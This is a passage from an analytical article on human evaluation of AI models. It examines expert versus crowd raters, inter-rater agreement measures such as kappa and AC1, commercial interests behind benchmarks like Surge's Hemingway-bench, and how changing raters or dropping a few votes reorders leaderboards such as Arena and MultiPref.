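Organisers can also ask raters to give reasons for their preferences, which makes it easier to notice a rater who hasn't read the answers. Few people give reasons when they don't have to. On MedArena, only 153 of 1,571 preferences (9.7%) came with one. OpenAI and Surge required raters to explain their choices.

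For GDPval, OpenAI used feedback to improve tasks as well as screen them. Experienced reviewers commented on drafts and returned them for revision. OpenAI promoted people who consistently wrote good tasks to reviewer, and the best reviewers to lead reviewer. It also asked other experts to re-examine a sample of tasks on which graders had preferred the human professional's work to GPT-5's. About 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5's version. Even professionals who spend an hour on a comparison often disagree about which version is better, which is a good reason to have several graders for each item.

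Finally, an organiser can dismiss a careless rater and delete that person's past ratings, whereas an anonymous visitor whom Arena blocks can come back from another internet address. But the organiser may also dismiss people with unusual taste. The remaining raters would then agree more, partly because the organiser had removed people who disagreed.

### Small pools, chosen prompts and slow updates

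These checks are easier with few raters, but a small group may not represent its profession. Only 16 of SciArena's first 102 researchers worked in healthcare, compared with 42 in engineering, so its first healthcare ranking depended on those students' preferences.

A small group can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Suppose 50 writers each make 100 comparisons. The usual margin of error is calculated as if all 5,000 comparisons were independent, although each writer's taste affects 100 of them. Another 5,000 comparisons from the same people would narrow the margin without showing what other writers prefer. A statistician can allow for this by repeatedly recalculating the scores with different sets of writers, instead of different sets of comparisons. Surge doesn't say which method it uses or how many writers took part.

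Most of these organisers also choose the prompts, and the choice can affect the result. Real-POCQi used questions from users of OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, and OpenEvidence won. In comparisons of accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, compared with 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark.

The organiser's choice of prompts can also affect a model's results. GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions, and graders considered 89% of the tasks in the public set well specified. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out guidance such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Surge doesn't publish its mix of everyday and demanding prompts. Its judges thought one version of GPT-5.2 was excellent at emails and marketing copy but weak at creative work, so a benchmark with more emails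 would probably rank it higher.

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognised some models by how they wrote, even though the models' names were hidden. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Adding a new model to GDPval's public set would take one person about a year of full-time work. The set has 220 tasks, and at nine comparisons per task, graders would make 1,980 comparisons of just over an hour each. OpenAI lists cost among the benchmark's limitations and offers an automated grader as a cheaper, less reliable option. Surge's 35 entries show that a company willing to pay can keep an expert ranking reasonably up to date.

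SciArena relied more on volunteers after its first phase, and its interactive site closed on 15 July 2026. The closing notice from the Allen Institute for AI, which hosted the site, lists 1,693 users and 3,919 votes. That is an average of 2.3 votes per user, close to the average for Arena's early visitors. The SciArena paper reports far more votes, 20,832. The notice may count only votes from the public site, but it doesn't explain the difference.

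### Surge's commercial interest

Surge sells expert judgement, and Hemingway-bench advertises it. The ranking appears under a banner for the company's data and training products. In describing its method, Surge criticises two cheaper alternatives, an LLM judge and Arena's public vote, for rewarding prose that looks impressive at first glance. Mercor, another company that supplies expert evaluations, draws a similar contrast between Arena and its own APEX benchmarks. Mercor is less critical of Arena and recommends that customers use both, but its comparison also ends with an invitation to contact the company.

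Surge has a commercial interest in criticizing Arena, but its criticism could still be right. Many Arena voters may well decide within seconds, as Surge claims, although it gives no timings to support this. Arena also has its own reasons to defend public voting. Surge's comparisons between methods need stronger evidence than its ranking of models, because it benefits if readers conclude that only skilled people can judge writing but has no obvious reason to prefer Gemini to Kimi.

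The main such comparison involves EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark that uses a version of Claude as its judge. Surge AI found that this judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". In one example, a user asked for a story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown about leaving high school for college. Several of Surge's judges unanimously preferred a story by Gemini 3 Flash to one by Kimi K2 that had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The automated judge marked Kimi's story down for verbosity and "poetic overload", but preferred it on seven other qualities, including coherence.

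Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement if there were no ties. The grader's 43% is lower, but Surge doesn't say how many comparisons the figure covers. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, and the grader might be no worse than a coin. With 1,000, the margin would be about 3 points, and the grader would tend to prefer the writing that experts reject. The words "as little as" also suggest that 43% was the lowest of several results.

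The figure should also be compared with how often the writers agreed with one another. If two writers agreed only 60% of the time, no grader could match them both much more often than that. OpenAI published both numbers for GDPval. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another (71%).

Results for a single grader can also vary greatly from task to task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as graders of clinical answers. On one set of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% of the time, more than the physicians agreed with one another (77%). On another set, its agreement was no higher than 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74%. Quoting only one of these results could make automated grading look hopeless or experts look unnecessary. Surge's examples are good evidence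 that one grader, built on an older model, favors ornate prose, but they are much weaker evidence about automated graders in general.

Another conflict of interest is possible if an AI company trained its model on writing or ratings from Surge's workforce. The model might have learned those workers' preferences and gained an advantage when the same people judged it. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model on Arena's data. Surge doesn't say in its account whether any of the companies it ranks are customers.

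Outsiders could check most of this if Surge released the individual comparisons, with the prompt, both answers, the scores, the time taken and an anonymous code for each judge. They could then recalculate the ranking, see how many judges it depends on, measure how often the judges agree and test whether removing a few of them changes the order. To check the 43% figure, they would also need the automated grader's verdict on each item and the other results from the same analysis. Surge could disclose the remaining conflict of interest by listing which of the ranked companies are its customers.

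Feng and colleagues show that such disclosure is possible even when the commercial interest is stronger. OpenEvidence supplied their questions and sent out the surveys, and just over half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. The researchers published the questions, answers, ratings and code, and reported results separately for physicians with and without accounts. OpenEvidence still led among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

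Surge has one good reason to withhold some material, because AI companies could train their models on published prompts. It could avoid that risk by releasing old comparisons as it replaces the prompts, or by giving independent researchers private access to the full set.

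## How often do raters agree with one another?

Two experts comparing the same pair of AI outputs usually agree 60% to 90% of the time. Expertise helps most when raters have learned a common standard and the outputs differ in something that standard covers, such as a factual error. When both outputs are good and the choice is a matter of taste, experts often disagree too. Raw agreement percentages can mislead because they rise whenever one model is much better than the other. Arena's 2024 check of its voters has this problem.

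### Arena's check of its voters

Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 past comparisons, apparently for each of two pairings: GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B, and GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, two Berkeley graduate students who checked facts as they went, agreed with the original voters on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons. They agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama comparisons and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 comparisons. All three models are now obsolete, but agreement can be calculated the same way for any benchmark.

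The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts with no correct answer, where either response is defensible. They estimate the further gap between voters and experts at 5 to 10 percentage points and attribute it mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This explanation fits the Llama items, where the experts agreed with each other far more than with the voters. It fits the GPT-3.5 items less well, because the voters agreed with Expert 2 on 83.1% of them, more often than Expert 1 did.

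In comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with Llama, the voters and Expert 1 agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance. The voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time, and Expert 1 chose it 89.4% of the time. If each had chosen at random at those rates, both would have picked GPT-4 Turbo on 72.6% of items and Llama on 2.0%, so they would have agreed on 74.6%.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Raters | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
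|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

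The chance and kappa columns are calculated from the published win rates, assuming that raters had only two options, with no ties, and that all the percentages describe the same items. Both assumptions are uncertain. The win rates match whole-number counts out of 160, but some of the agreement rates do not, so the researchers may have left out ties or other items.

The sample is also lopsided, because raters seldom preferred Llama's answer. Of the 160 Llama items, voters preferred Llama's answer on about 30 and Expert 1 preferred it on about 17, but both preferred it on only about two. Chance would produce about three. The two experts both preferred Llama's answer on about 11 items, where chance would produce about two. Each kappa therefore depends on a handful of items and has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2 to 0.3. The difference between −0.07 and 0.51 is probably real, but the reversed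 order on the GPT-3.5 items could easily be due to chance.

There could be a real difference even if the voters were careful, because they judged answers to their own questions while the experts judged answers to other people's. A voter who wanted a quick reply might sensibly reject a longer, more accurate one, and the researchers would count this as a disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo was also clearly the strongest of the three models, so the sample cannot show how well voters and experts agree on evenly matched models, which are the hardest to rank.

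Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on lopsided data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a clear example. Pairs of scientists checked whether 908 comments from reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of the comments, but because most comments were correct, kappa was only 0.28. An alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.82. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

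chance = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the average share of items that the two raters give the more common label. If q is 88%, AC1's formula puts chance agreement at 21%, while kappa's puts it at about 79%. On the Llama items in Arena's data, AC1 is 0.64 between the voters and Expert 1 and 0.87 between the two experts. On the GPT-3.5 items, it is 0.61 between the voters and one expert, 0.76 between the voters and the other, and 0.73 between the two experts.

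Kappa better shows whether raters notice the same exceptions, such as cases where the weaker model gave the better answer. AC1 is closer to the everyday meaning of agreement. For Arena, both measures indicate that the experts agreed with each other more than with the voters on the Llama items, with no clear difference on the GPT-3.5 items.

### When experts agree more than other people

In a larger comparison, on creative writing, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*) recruited 28 readers trained at leading American graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both imitating the same famous author. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style, without knowing who had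 written which.

| Judgement | Type of AI text | Kappa, trained writers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | Prompted model | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Writing quality | Prompted model | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Closeness to the author's style | Model trained further on the author's books | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Writing quality | Model trained further on the author's books | 0.67 | 0.12 |

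When choices split about evenly, a kappa of 0.10 means that two people agree about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary more. Inattention would also produce a low kappa, but general readers' kappa for style rose from 0.10 to 0.26 when the AI had been trained on the author's books, so at least some of them were responding to the text.

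The trained writers' advantage in agreement is large and appears in all four rows. They had studied in similar programmes, where students learn to discuss each other's prose in similar terms. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared taste as well as skill, and kappa cannot distinguish the two.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about where training helps. The researchers studied 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to be supportive. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three LLMs rated the replies on 21 questions, such as whether a reply gave practical advice or dismissed the person's emotions. Because the questions used scales of three to seven points, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes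 a one-point disagreement much less than a four-point one.

Kappas between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The paper reports the median kappa between crowdworkers and experts as 0.33 in its detailed results but 0.20 in its discussion. The table shows seven of the questions. The LLM is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What raters judged about the reply | Experts with one another | Crowdworkers with experts | LLM with experts |
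|---|---|---|---|
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifted the focus to the writer of the reply | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Would make the person feel seen | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Communicated an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
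| Was easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less when they had to guess what the writer intended or how the reply would feel. Crowdworkers fell short of the experts' own level of agreement on 17 of the 21 questions. The four exceptions included whether a reply was easy to understand and whether it was on topic, which take little training in communication to judge.

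Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. By the experts' definitions, this is a systematic error. In one set of conversations, the experts considered some replies dismissive. In 48% of the conversations with such replies, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair because up to 11 crowdworkers rated each conversation, which made an unusual answer more likely.

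Kumar and colleagues' figures on training crowdworkers are more encouraging than their conclusion, which is that training does not close the gap with experts. One group of crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Their kappas with the experts on three questions were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, well above most of the other crowdworkers' results. On two of the questions, they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. The trained group used a simpler three-point scale, which may explain part of their higher agreement.

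The study's three experts were also its co-authors, and one had trained with another, so they may agree more than unconnected experts would. The LLM's instructions included example conversations with experts' scores, which probably helped it match their ratings. Its low agreement with the experts on dismissive replies is more striking given that help, and it matters because a supportive chatbot should avoid being dismissive.

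Agreement among experts also doesn't prove that they are right. For nine of the questions, the recipients of the replies also gave ratings. On six of these, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more than experts did (a median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11). The researchers suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may both have been too polite. But the recipients' opinion is hard to dismiss if the aim is to learn whether a reply comforts people.

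### When the task is the limit

Experts agreed only moderately in the recent study with the most comparisons, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI models. They employed 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, and had three of them judge each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.41. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

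This raw agreement is slightly lower than the 72.8% between Arena's voters and Expert 1, but the kappa is far higher because the experts chose the first and second reports about equally often, so chance agreement was only about 50%. Lv and colleagues had also made the task hard on purpose, since easy choices would be of little use for training their model. They discarded reports with obvious errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best reports for each question.

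Agreement varied by topic. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, where experts can check more of the content, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Raw agreement was similar in OpenAI's GDPval, where professionals agreed 71% of the time about work in their own occupations. The two experts in MultiPref, by contrast, disagreed on 50.1% of items.

Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model that learns to predict these preferences, but this is true only under one explanation of why the experts disagree. Suppose the experts always agree on 43% of pairs and are evenly divided on the rest. Two of them will agree 71.4% of the time, and no model can predict the majority's choice more often than that. Now suppose every pair contains a better report, and each expert picks it 83% of the time. Two experts will again agree 71.4% of the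 time, but a model that always picks the better report will match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. Three judgements per pair cannot distinguish these explanations, because under both, all three experts would agree on about 57% of pairs.

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers with at least a year of professional experience to compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile app screens. Two designers agreed 62.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.25. If every pair had a better screen and each designer had the same chance of picking it, that chance would have to be 75% to match that agreement rate, and the designers would split 11 to 9 or closer on about 25 pairs. The researchers found at least 106 such pairs. Many pairs therefore had no generally preferred screen, and more careful rating would not have produced agreement on them.

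Individual designers had stable but different tastes, so their choices on those pairs weren't random either. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's later choices better than a model trained on all the designers' choices, even though the second model had 20 times as much data.

Agreement also varied by type of screen. Designers agreed 72% of the time about forms, which have a clear layout and purpose, but only 54% to 57% of the time about login pages, camera screens and media players. Across 20 types of screen, they agreed more on the types where they more often called one design "much better". They may therefore have disagreed about some login pages because the two designs were about equally good.

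Experts can differ most on the most serious questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to people describing mental health problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, below the common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on replies about suicide and self-harm and highest on replies about attention deficit disorder. Two psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed about what good care is, not about what the replies said.

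There were only three psychiatrists, so one unusual rater could explain much of this. Agreement also depends on the questions raters answer. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who rated simulated conversations. Its developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow, which they credit with improving agreement between clinicians and LLM judges. The two studies used different statistics and different conversations, so 0.30 and 0.77 are not directly comparable. But a gap this large makes it unlikely that clinicians simply cannot agree about mental health. They may agree about whether a chatbot took a specific precaution and still disagree about how good its reply was overall, so narrow questions improve agreement partly by leaving out the matters on which experts differ.

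Sometimes raters disagree because the material contains too little of what they are supposed to judge. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) describes experts rating counselling sessions in which AI models played both the counsellor and the client. On four of the five scales, the reliability of a single expert's score was between 0.20 and 0.26. On the fifth, which covered how the counsellor handled a client's reluctance to change, it was 0.03. The experts explained that the simulated clients were compliant and gave the counsellor little resistance to handle.

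Averaging several experts' ratings helps when each expert can judge the same quality at least weakly. The study reports reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged scores on the four better scales, but notes that these figures do not directly describe its panels of eight to ten experts. The standard formula for averaging ratings gives a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78 for panels of that size, still far higher than for one expert. On the fifth scale, even the reliability the study reports for averaged scores was only 0.30.

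### Comparing outputs or scoring them

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters agree more when they compare artworks than when they score them. They recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting and gave each group of five specialists 50 paintings in its own field. The specialists scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. After a two-day rest, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities.

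The researchers turned each specialist's answers into a ranking of the paintings and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.795 when specialists compared paintings and 0.697 when they scored them. The researchers also converted the scores into comparisons, by treating the painting with the higher score as the winner, so that both methods covered the same pairs. Kappa was 0.37 for the direct comparisons and 0.31 for the converted scores. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% when they scored them.

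Scores are difficult partly because specialists use the scale differently. One gave the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem, and they helped most on the overall judgement and on artistic conception, where written criteria are hardest to apply.

The improvement was modest, and comparing took the specialists about 108 hours in total, against 7 for scoring. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgements, so the extra work does not fully explain the improvement. However, the specialists always scored first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The study also used paintings by people, not AI outputs. Even with comparisons, explicit criteria and raters from the same specialism, a kappa of 0.37 indicates considerable disagreement.

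### Asking the same person twice

Two raters may disagree because they want different things or because each chooses somewhat unpredictably. Asking one person to repeat a judgement helps separate these explanations. If people reverse their own choices 20% of the time when asked again, two people with identical tastes will also disagree about 20% of the time. Any disagreement beyond that probably comes from differences in taste, knowledge or circumstances.

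In the painting study, each specialist judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same answer on 78.3% to 93.3% of them, depending on the specialist. These figures may be too high because some specialists could have remembered their answers after such a short gap. Specialists who preferred painting A to B and B to C also almost always preferred A to C. No specialist broke this pattern more than 4.5% of the time.

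Raters can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, not which was better. Their ratings changed little when they later saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. But agreement between people was low for similarity of meaning (0.33 on a kappa-like measure) and higher for similarity of form (0.61). As in the study of supportive replies, people agreed more about features they could see on the page.

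SciArena has the most useful repeat test. Researchers agreed with their own earlier judgements 94% of the time (kappa 0.91) and with another researcher's 82% of the time (kappa 0.76). Zhao and colleagues also report the results by field, which are more informative.

| Field | Same researcher, two weeks or more later | Second researcher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 91% | 87% | 4 points |
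| Engineering | 93% | 82% | 11 points |
| Natural science | 94% | 82% | 12 points |
| Humanities and social science | 96% | 78% | 18 points |

Researchers in the humanities and social sciences were the most consistent with themselves and the least consistent with one another. Their disagreements can't be mostly slips, because the same people would then have changed their own answers more often. In healthcare, a second researcher agreed with the first almost as often as the first did on a second attempt. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with another researcher was 4 points in healthcare and 18 in the humanities and social sciences. With only 100 questions in each field, that contrast is only just larger than chance would readily produce. Some of the disagreement between researchers may also come from the study's design, since the first researcher had asked the question and knew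 what it was for, while the second had to guess.

Raters are not always highly consistent with their own earlier choices, even when they judge answers to their own questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used requests from paid crowdworkers' own ChatGPT histories. For each request, a model wrote one answer with access to personal information about the crowdworker and one without. Ten of the crowdworkers judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Another person with the same tastes would therefore agree with them only about 68% of the time.

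SciArena's researchers reached 94%, but this doesn't show that experts are more consistent than crowdworkers, because the two tasks differ too much. SciArena's answers usually came from different models, and researchers could check them against scientific papers. The crowdworkers were choosing between two answers by the same model, and no one could check whether it was wrong to prefer a more personal one. The margin of error on 75 comparisons is also about 11 points either way.

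The crowdworkers also said how strongly they preferred an answer. When they had called an answer "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference could be chance in such a small sample, but it fits the designers' tendency to agree more about screens when their preferences were strong. Because of it, the researchers dropped the slight preferences from the data they used to train and test their model. Arena's voters can't say that they only slightly prefer an answer, so their slight preferences count as much as their strong ones.

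## Does changing the raters change which model wins?

Changing the raters can easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores, though it rarely does so when the scores are far apart. Raters who disagree about many individual outputs can still produce the same ranking, because much of their disagreement cancels out when a benchmark averages thousands of comparisons. The best estimates suggest that a new rater pool typically shifts a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which is more than the gap between adjacent models on a crowded leaderboard.

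### Two rater pools, one ranking

The most direct test is to have crowd and expert raters judge the same answers, as in the MultiPref dataset. It covers six models and records preferences on a five-point scale. Anik Jha, an independent researcher, analysed the dataset in *Whose Gold?*.

Each pool had two raters, so many comparisons have no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these (about 680). They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 (about 265). On the rest of the 680, one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons on which each pool is unanimous are probably easier.

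Jha then ranked the six models by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times.

Both results can be true because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a model's win rate. Suppose the two pools pick opposite winners in 100 of a model's 1,000 comparisons. If the experts favour the model in 50 of those and the crowdworkers favour it in the other 50, its win rate is the same in both pools. If the split is 60 to 40, its win rate differs by 2 points. That difference affects the ranking only when it exceeds the model's lead over a neighbour.

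In MultiPref, the models' win rates among crowdworkers differed from those among experts by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons. Even if the two groups had named opposite winners at random on 30% of them, a model's win rate would typically have shifted by only about 0.9 points. The two groups' preferences among the models therefore probably differed slightly.

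### How close two models must be to swap

Two neighbouring models swap places when their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points and assumes that it is normally distributed. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart, or 0.31 standard deviations, which gives a 38% chance of swapping. The chance falls to 5% for models 4.3 points apart.

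Adding models to a leaderboard usually narrows the gaps between them and creates more pairs that could swap ranks. Jha calculated the effect by spreading different numbers of models evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

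The calculation assumes that changing the pool affects each model independently. It also takes the size of the shifts from only six models, so the estimate of 2.6 points is rough. If the true figure were half as large, the chance for ten models would fall from 86% to about 33%, but for twenty it would still be about 99%.

Jha supports the table with a second calculation, which resampled the MultiPref comparisons and rebuilt both rankings. At least one model moved 28% of the time, and the resampling hardly ever reversed more than one pair. This matches the table's figure for six models, but it supports the table less than it appears to, because the table assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points. The real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5, and putting them into the same formula gives a chance of about 61%. Resampling also measures something different, because it varies the comparisons and keeps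 the same two pools. The table reasonably illustrates why large leaderboards are more sensitive, but its exact percentages have little independent support.

Arena's leading models are much closer together than MultiPref's. On 18 November 2026, the top ten in Arena's text ranking ran from 1,526 points to 1,498, an average gap of about 3 between neighbours. For evenly matched models, a change of 2.6 percentage points in win rate corresponds to about 18 Arena points. If a new rater pool affected Arena's models as much as it affected those in MultiPref, it could reorder most of the top ten. It would be very unlikely to bring the hundredth model, 87 points behind the first, near the top.

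### The rule for split votes

The two experts disagreed on half of the MultiPref comparisons, so on the full dataset the experts' "majority" often depends on the rule used to settle splits. Jha tried four rules. Under "A, then B, then tie", for example, a comparison counts as a win for A if either rater chose A, and as a win for B if one rater chose B and the other called a tie.

| Rule for splits within a pool | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Models that move |
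|---|---|---|---|
| None (only comparisons where both pools are unanimous) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Crowdworkers and experts name opposite winners on 2.5% or 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule used. A published figure for disagreement between two pools of raters therefore means little unless the rule is also given.

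The last rule reverses the order of four of the 15 pairs of models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which B wins 1.78 times as often as A, rather than to a difference between the raters. The opposite rule, which favours B, leaves the ranking unchanged, which supports this explanation.

However, one result in the paper doesn't fit the rule Jha reports using for the ranking. Jha also tested whether the pools disagreed more when the two models were close in quality, and found that they didn't. The pools gave different labels on 48.1% of comparisons between the closest models and 51.4% between the furthest apart. With the middle group, these figures average about 50%. That matches the rule that moved four models, whereas the rule Jha reports using gives 44.9%. The two analyses may have used different rules. Jha has promised to release the code, which would show whether they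 did.

### Skilled pools and LLM judges

Jha repeated the test on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions from 2023. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts had both judged 292 of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time (about 21 items). All six models again ranked the same with either group's labels.

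Both MT-Bench groups were skilled, yet they reversed each other's choices about as often as experts and crowdworkers did on MultiPref, so the 9.2% may have little to do with expertise. This is only a rough baseline, because the questions were different and 21 items is a small number. Splitting MultiPref's experts into two groups and comparing their rankings would give a better one.

Jha also tested three open-weight LLMs in place of human raters. Each LLM judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order. The table covers the comparisons on which each LLM gave the same verdict both times.

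| LLM judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Winner changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three LLM judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. If this is typical, a benchmark that replaces people with an LLM judge will produce a ranking closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. A company that advertises its judge's agreement with "humans" should also say whether those humans were crowdworkers or experts.

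The lean is small, though, and depends on which comparisons are counted. Jha had planned to count all of them, not only the consistent ones. Doing so shrinks the gap to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it is no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run of the second judge, with half as many comparisons, also failed to meet the standard Jha had set in advance.

Presentation had far larger effects. Order mattered, and changing only the format of one judge's answers altered its verdict on more than half of the items. Jha first thought that noisy verdicts explained the lean, but withdrew the idea because the most consistent judges leaned least. Another possible explanation is that developers had trained the LLMs on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing the training data.

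### When two votes decide the leader

Individual raters can matter even when the pool stays the same. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change a benchmark's leader. Their method estimates how much each vote adds to the leader's advantage over a rival, removes the votes that add most, and recalculates all the scores. This last step confirms that any change is real, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

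Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 early Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo (the paper is inconsistent about which was ahead). In the removed votes, one of these versions had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated GPT-4 Turbo's as clearly better both times.

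| Data | Who or what decided each result | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | The score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | An LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | An LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Skilled raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The basketball result suggests that careless voting is not the main cause. Basketball results don't depend on votes, yet removing 17 of more than 100,000 games changes the top team, because the best two teams have nearly equal records. The two GPT-4 models were also almost tied.

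The two-vote result is the worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Allowing for margins of error also makes the ranking slightly more robust, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

MT-Bench held up much better, and the researchers think the likely reasons are its carefully written questions and its 58 expert raters, who were mostly graduate students. But other results in the paper suggest that the raters' skill explains little of the difference. When an LLM judged instead, changing MT-Bench's leader still took 1.67% of the votes, about 90 times the share for Arena with an LLM judge. Expert raters raised MT-Bench's share only to 2.74%.

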